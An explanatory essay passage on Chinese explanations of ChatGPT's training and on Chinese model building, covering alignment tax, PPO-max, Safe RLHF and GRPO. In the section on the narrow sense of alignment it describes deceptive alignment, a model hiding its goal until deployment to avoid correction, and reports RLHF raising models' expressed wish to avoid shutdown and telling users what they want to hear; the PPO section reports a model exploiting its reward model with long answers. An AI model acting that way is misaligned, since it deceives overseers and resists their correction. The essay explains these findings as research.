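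Such gains look much smaller in released models. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 of them with their starting models, which could already reason at length. Solving problems that the starting model had missed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score, after subtracting the reverse cases. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. Training made some previously unsolved problems solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve even more, so the total hid the gain. Results may also differ for agents that use tools. In *KARL* (2026), a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen, although sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could never succeed.

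Whether an ability was "already there" before training depends largely on what the phrase means. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. It has the ability by the pass@k test, but someone who asks once will almost always get a wrong answer. If training raises its success rate to 80%, the ability will look entirely new to the user.

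*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the answer depends on the base model. Reinforcement learning can make whole solutions more common if the model already produces them sometimes, but it may fail if the model knows the individual steps and never combines them, because there is no success to reward. In Qu's tests on small models, a modest number of examples of combined steps was enough to get reinforcement learning working. This weakens an argument from data size, since a little supervised data made a large difference. Fu and colleagues were probably right that pretraining supplied most of what ChatGPT could do, but "all the abilities" was too strong.

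### Was alignment paid for in performance?

OpenAI's term for such a loss was "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues worried that if aligned models were less capable, people would have an incentive to use unaligned ones. Mixing pretraining text into the training recovered most of InstructGPT's losses on public tests and lifted it above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. Some losses remained, so they claimed only that RLHF was a "low-tax" technique.

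Fu and colleagues called the loss of performance "trading performance for alignment" (牺牲性能换取与人类的对齐), but their own evidence suggests that the loss was at least partly a fault in the training rather than inherent to the method. They described text-davinci-003 as both more aligned than text-davinci-002 and less damaged by the process, and suggested that OpenAI had achieved this by mixing language modelling into the training.

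The size of the alignment tax also depends on which tasks count as performance. Public tests tend to measure classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Contractors strongly preferred InstructGPT on customers' prompts. Fu and colleagues had a stronger case on in-context learning, where the loss affected researchers and developers who relied on examples in their prompts.

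### What the narrow sense left out

Fu's glossary defines an aligned model as one whose sentences are acceptable. Xiong requires both the goal designers set in training and the goal the model actually pursues to agree with human values. Outer alignment concerns whether the designers' goal agrees with those values, and inner alignment concerns whether the model has adopted that goal. The survey borrows an analogy from evolution, which selects for having descendants, although many of the people it produced choose not to have children.

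A model with a different goal might even hide it, behaving well until deployment so that its trainers don't change it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Such a model would produce the sentences people expect and pass the glossary's test.

Xiong pointed out that human feedback alone will not work for tasks too hard for people to assess, and described proposals for scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. The survey also reports evidence that RLHF had strengthened language models' expressed desire to avoid shutdown and their tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear. Readers who knew alignment only as a way to make ChatGPT polite and useful would not have expected either result.

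The phrase "aligning with humans" does not specify which humans. Xiong asked whether the values should be those of all humanity or of particular countries and cultures, and how to keep small interest groups from taking control of the process. Che and colleagues had at least warned in the Harbin report that unrepresentative annotators could introduce bias. Fu and colleagues did not discuss the question.

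*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, published in English in October 2023 by a team led from Peking University, took a similarly broad view. It named robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality as the aims of alignment, and covered checking and governing AI systems as well as training them. Liu and colleagues instead put SFT and RLHF under alignment with human preferences, and had a separate section on making models 安全可控 ("safe and controllable"). That section covers constraining what models write and attacks such as data theft and hidden triggers planted in training, but not the control of systems more capable than people.

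The early explainers had good reason not to survey alignment as a whole. They wanted to know how OpenAI had built ChatGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues had used the word for a way of making current models more useful and less harmful. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this approach does not directly address problems that would arise only with superhuman systems. Xiong was also writing later, after public warnings from prominent researchers in spring 2023 had made the larger risks hard to ignore.

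Still, the explainers could have found much of the missing material in the paper. Ouyang and colleagues presented RLHF as a building block for aligning more capable systems, and devoted a section to the question "Who are we aligning to?". They named the contractors, OpenAI's researchers and its customers. Many of those customers had come from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees.

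## Did the explainers help Chinese teams build their own models?

Chinese teams were training large language models before the ChatGPT explainers appeared. Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI released GLM-130B, a base model with 130 billion parameters, in August 2022. Explainers of SFT and RLHF came too late to help such a team train its base model, but they could have helped it turn that model into a chatbot.

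| Date | Explainers | Builders |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | | Tsinghua releases GLM-130B |
| 18 December 2022 | Fu and Guo finish the Chinese version of Fu's essay | |
| 7 February 2023 | | Baidu announces Ernie Bot (文心一言) |
| 8 February | | Alibaba confirms that it is testing a rival to ChatGPT |
| 17 February | Qi's online talk | |
| 20 February | | Fudan University launches MOSS |
| 27 February | | Chinese press reports a Tencent project, HunyuanAide |
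| 6 March | Harbin report | |
| 14 March | | Tsinghua releases ChatGLM-6B |

Baidu made its announcement seven weeks after Fu's translation, which is too soon to have trained a large base model from scratch. Che and colleagues noted in the Harbin report that Baidu was building on its existing Wenxin models. They also listed JD.com's plan for an "industrial version" of ChatGPT and iFlytek's plan to put a similar model into a learning device for students. The companies gave product names and launch dates but no training methods, so their plans don't show which of InstructGPT's steps they meant to follow.

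### What Tsinghua and Fudan built

Yuxiao Dong (东) gave an insider's account of Tsinghua's work in *从千亿模型 GLM-130B到ChatGLM的一点尝试* ("Some attempts at getting from GLM-130B to ChatGLM"), slides from about the end of May 2023. The GLM-130B project began in December 2021, and the main training run lasted from 6 May to 3 July 2022. The team trained the model on 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English.

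Dong thought the hardest part was keeping the training stable. The team calculated part of the network at higher numerical precision and reduced the gradients (the signals that adjust a model's parameters) in the network's first layer. It also had to cope with frequent hardware faults and adapt its software to several kinds of processor, including Chinese ones, and an explanation of InstructGPT would not have helped with any of these problems.

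Tsinghua then trained the model on more text, taking the total past 600 billion tokens, and used SFT alone to make a version called InstructGLM. ChatGLM followed in early 2023. Dong labelled both the full-sized ChatGLM and the small open version, ChatGLM-6B, "SFT + RLHF". The label suggests Tsinghua used all three of InstructGPT's steps, but Dong did not name the reinforcement learning algorithm or say how much preference data was used. ChatGLM-6B could run in 6 gigabytes of graphics memory when compressed, and users had downloaded it two million times by late May.

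According to Che and colleagues, Fudan's MOSS was the first conversational large language model in China. In April 2023, Fudan published MOSS weights from the SFT stage. It had also trained a preference model, its name for a reward model, but had not yet released that model or the version of MOSS trained against it.

### Getting PPO to work

In February 2023, Luchen Technology (潞晨科技) released code for reproducing ChatGPT's training, including the reward model and PPO. The company makes Colossal-AI, a set of open-source tools for training a model across many processors. Teams using the code still needed a base model and human comparisons. Che and colleagues described Colossal-AI three weeks after the release, but only as a tool for parallel computing.

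Having the code did not guarantee a good model. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), Zheng, Dou and colleagues from Fudan's language-technology group and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, investigated why RLHF so often failed. They wrote that the cost of trial and error made researchers afraid to attempt RLHF. PPO needs four models at once: the model being trained, the SFT model for comparison, the reward model and the value function.

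They first trained two reward models with 7 billion parameters each. They used 160,000 published comparisons to train the English one, and for the Chinese one they hired professional annotators, who labelled 39,000 pairs of answers. In the cases where the Chinese model's scores differed most from the annotators' labels, it had given the higher score to a much longer answer that contained invented facts. For a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai (邹凯) was, it scored a long biography with the wrong birth date and birthplace above a short, correct one.

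Zheng and colleagues then ran ordinary PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model already trained with SFT on a million instructions. The reward rose and the training loss settled, as an engineer would hope, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers to be better. The model had learned to write long, predictable answers that the reward model scored too highly. They therefore advised engineers to watch the length of the answers, how predictable they are, and how far the model has moved from the SFT model.

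They went on to test many of the adjustments that earlier researchers had recommended:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running measure of their spread | No real improvement |
| Normalising rewards and cutting off extreme values | Stable for a while, with signs of the same collapse in longer training |
| Changing PPO's own limit on each update | Little effect |
| Adding a bonus for varied output | Worked with the right settings, but a 10% change in one of them made training fail |
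| Applying a KL penalty to each token | Stable in longer training |
| Skipping SFT before PPO | Severe loss of language ability |

The Fudan team concluded that constraints on the model, above all the KL penalty, determine whether PPO stays stable. Anthropic, an American AI company, had earlier given this penalty a weight of 0.001 and found it had little effect. The Fudan team used 0.05, fifty times as much, and found it critical. An engineer who knew what the penalty was for still had to run a series of expensive experiments to find out how large to make it.

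The team combined the most useful changes in a recipe called PPO-max:

- It normalises rewards using their past average and spread, cuts off extreme values and then subtracts the KL penalty.
- The value function starts as a copy of the reward model and gets some training of its own before PPO begins.
- The model learns only from recently written answers.
- Training includes some ordinary pretraining text, as InstructGPT's did, and limits the size of both the gradients and the value function's loss.

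Training with this recipe remained stable for 10,000 steps. The researchers arrived at it more through trial and error than through theory. In an appendix, they advise against combining limits on the value function with other adjustments to the scores, but PPO-max combines them.

Human judges preferred the English PPO-max model to its SFT version on 62% of the prompts testing harmlessness, and preferred the SFT version on 5%. The gap on helpfulness was much smaller, at 44% to 30%. The Chinese model also improved on both, but its scores on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, fell after PPO. OpenAI had reported the same kind of drop, which it called an "alignment tax". Adding pretraining text made the drop smaller in the Chinese model.

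Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare their models with ChatGPT, but only on harmlessness. The English model lost 45% of comparisons after SFT and 24% after PPO-max, while the Chinese model's losses fell from 37% to 29%. In their introduction they call this "comparable alignment performance with ChatGPT", which is too generous because their models still trailed ChatGPT on the one quality they compared. The drop in losses is good evidence that PPO-max improved on SFT, at least for small models.

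The English reward model had a different weakness. It marked down answers that honestly admitted a lack of information, because they were less helpful. A single score has to settle such conflicts between aims, and engineers cannot easily see how it has done so. Researchers at Peking University avoided this with Safe RLHF, the method behind their Beaver models of 2023. Their annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A reward model learned the first set of judgements and a cost model learned the second. Training then looks for answers with the highest reward R whose average cost C stays within a limit d:

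$$\max_\phi \; E[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[C(x,y)] \le d$$

Here φ stands for the language model's parameters, x for the prompt and y for the answer. When the model's answers exceed the limit on harm, the training procedure automatically gives harm more weight, and it reduces that weight once they are back within it. With ordinary RLHF, developers must set the balance in advance through their choice of data or scores.

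### Evidence that builders used the explainers

At least one Chinese research team cited an explainer. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), written in English by a team led from Renmin University of China, cites the essay by Fu and colleagues when discussing where the abilities of GPT models come from. Zheng and colleagues cite that survey in their first sentence, but only to support the general point that language models have made great progress. The survey's citation shows that Chinese specialists read Fu's essay and took it seriously, but not that anyone used it to train a model.

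Zheng and colleagues list 40 references and Che and colleagues list 100, but neither paper cites Fu's essay or any article on Zhihu. The omission means less in the Harbin paper by Che and colleagues, because its bibliography is a poor record of what they had read. For the Likert scale, a common way of recording opinions, it cites a 1933 German paper on histamine and the stomach, and one of its references for model compression is a study of street greenery and walking.

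Parts of the Harbin report resemble Fu's argument. Both trace ChatGPT to code-davinci-002, connect step-by-step reasoning with training on code, and say that instruction tuning brings out what a model already contains. But Che and colleagues credit the link between code and reasoning to a large evaluation of language models by Liang and colleagues, so they had at least one other source. Someone in Harbin may well have read Fu's essay, which had been available in Chinese for eleven weeks, but the resemblance doesn't prove it.

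Dong's slides raise the same difficulty. They include a family tree of OpenAI's models that runs from GPT-3 through code-davinci-002 to ChatGPT, much as Fu and colleagues had reconstructed it. Dong does not credit the tree to anyone and could have assembled it from OpenAI's documentation. The slides link to OpenAI's own page on InstructGPT and to a talk of 25 May 2023 by Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI. Of the two, only the page appeared early enough to have guided ChatGLM.

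Dong was also an explainer, and compared the three stages of training to reading books, getting an education and fitting into society (读书, 受教育, 社会接轨). At Tsinghua, at least, some of the people who built a model also explained the method. In the acknowledgements, Dong thanks Zhipu AI, three Tsinghua laboratories and the organisations that supplied computing power. Jie Tang (唐) gives much the same list in *GLM*, a 2024 lecture, and repeats Dong's judgement that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had revealed a generation gap (代差) between Chinese research and OpenAI's. Neither mentions an explainer, though people rarely acknowledge articles they read casually.

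One Chinese teaching text did clearly influence the Fudan experiments. *Easy RL*, a reinforcement learning textbook published in Beijing in 2022, warns that learning from too large a store of old answers leads to wrong estimates of which answers are good. Zheng and colleagues tested this on a language model and found the harm less severe than they had expected. However, the book was about reinforcement learning in general and came out in the same year as ChatGPT.

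Other kinds of help are much easier to document. Zheng and colleagues wrote that open base models, including Meta's LLaMA and a version of it further trained on Chinese text, had quickly brought the field to the SFT stage. They used both in their own experiments, along with the pretraining term from the InstructGPT paper and English preference data from Anthropic. They drew on English-language studies of reinforcement learning in games and robotics for the details of PPO. A team with this material and some experienced staff could have managed without a Chinese explanation of ChatGPT, though perhaps more slowly.

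Che and colleagues recognised that knowing the method was only part of the problem. They cited an estimate that one training run for GPT-3 would take 355 years on a single graphics processor and cost $4.6 million. They also complained that OpenAI and Google kept their best training data private, while public data was full of noise. Help from explainers is seldom cited, but they are most likely to have helped newcomers, such as students and engineers from other fields, who needed to understand the three steps before they could use the papers and code.

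### From PPO to GRPO

Chinese laboratories have since changed the reinforcement learning step of RLHF, which the explainers taught least well. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) still describes PPO as the standard algorithm for RLHF and includes Fudan's PPO-max as a more stable variant. But it says PPO is inefficient because the model has to generate new answers for every update.

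The Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with a different expense, the value function. In 2024 it introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of G answers to the same prompt. Training then compares each answer's reward r_i with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

A_i is the answer's advantage, "mean" is the group's average reward and "std" is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of spread. If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The group's average replaces the value function,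 which removes one of the four models that PPO needs. If a program can check the answers, the reward model is unnecessary too.

DeepSeek used GRPO for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and Alibaba used it to train the reasoning of its Qwen3 models later that year. DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from a base model without SFT. Zheng and colleagues had tried the same shortcut in 2023 and failed. But R1-Zero was far larger than their model and learned from problems with checkable answers, so its success doesn't show that they were wrong about small chatbots. R1-Zero often mixed languages and gave answers that were hard to read, and DeepSeek brought SFT back for R1. DeepSeek still used reward models based on preferences for open-ended requests.
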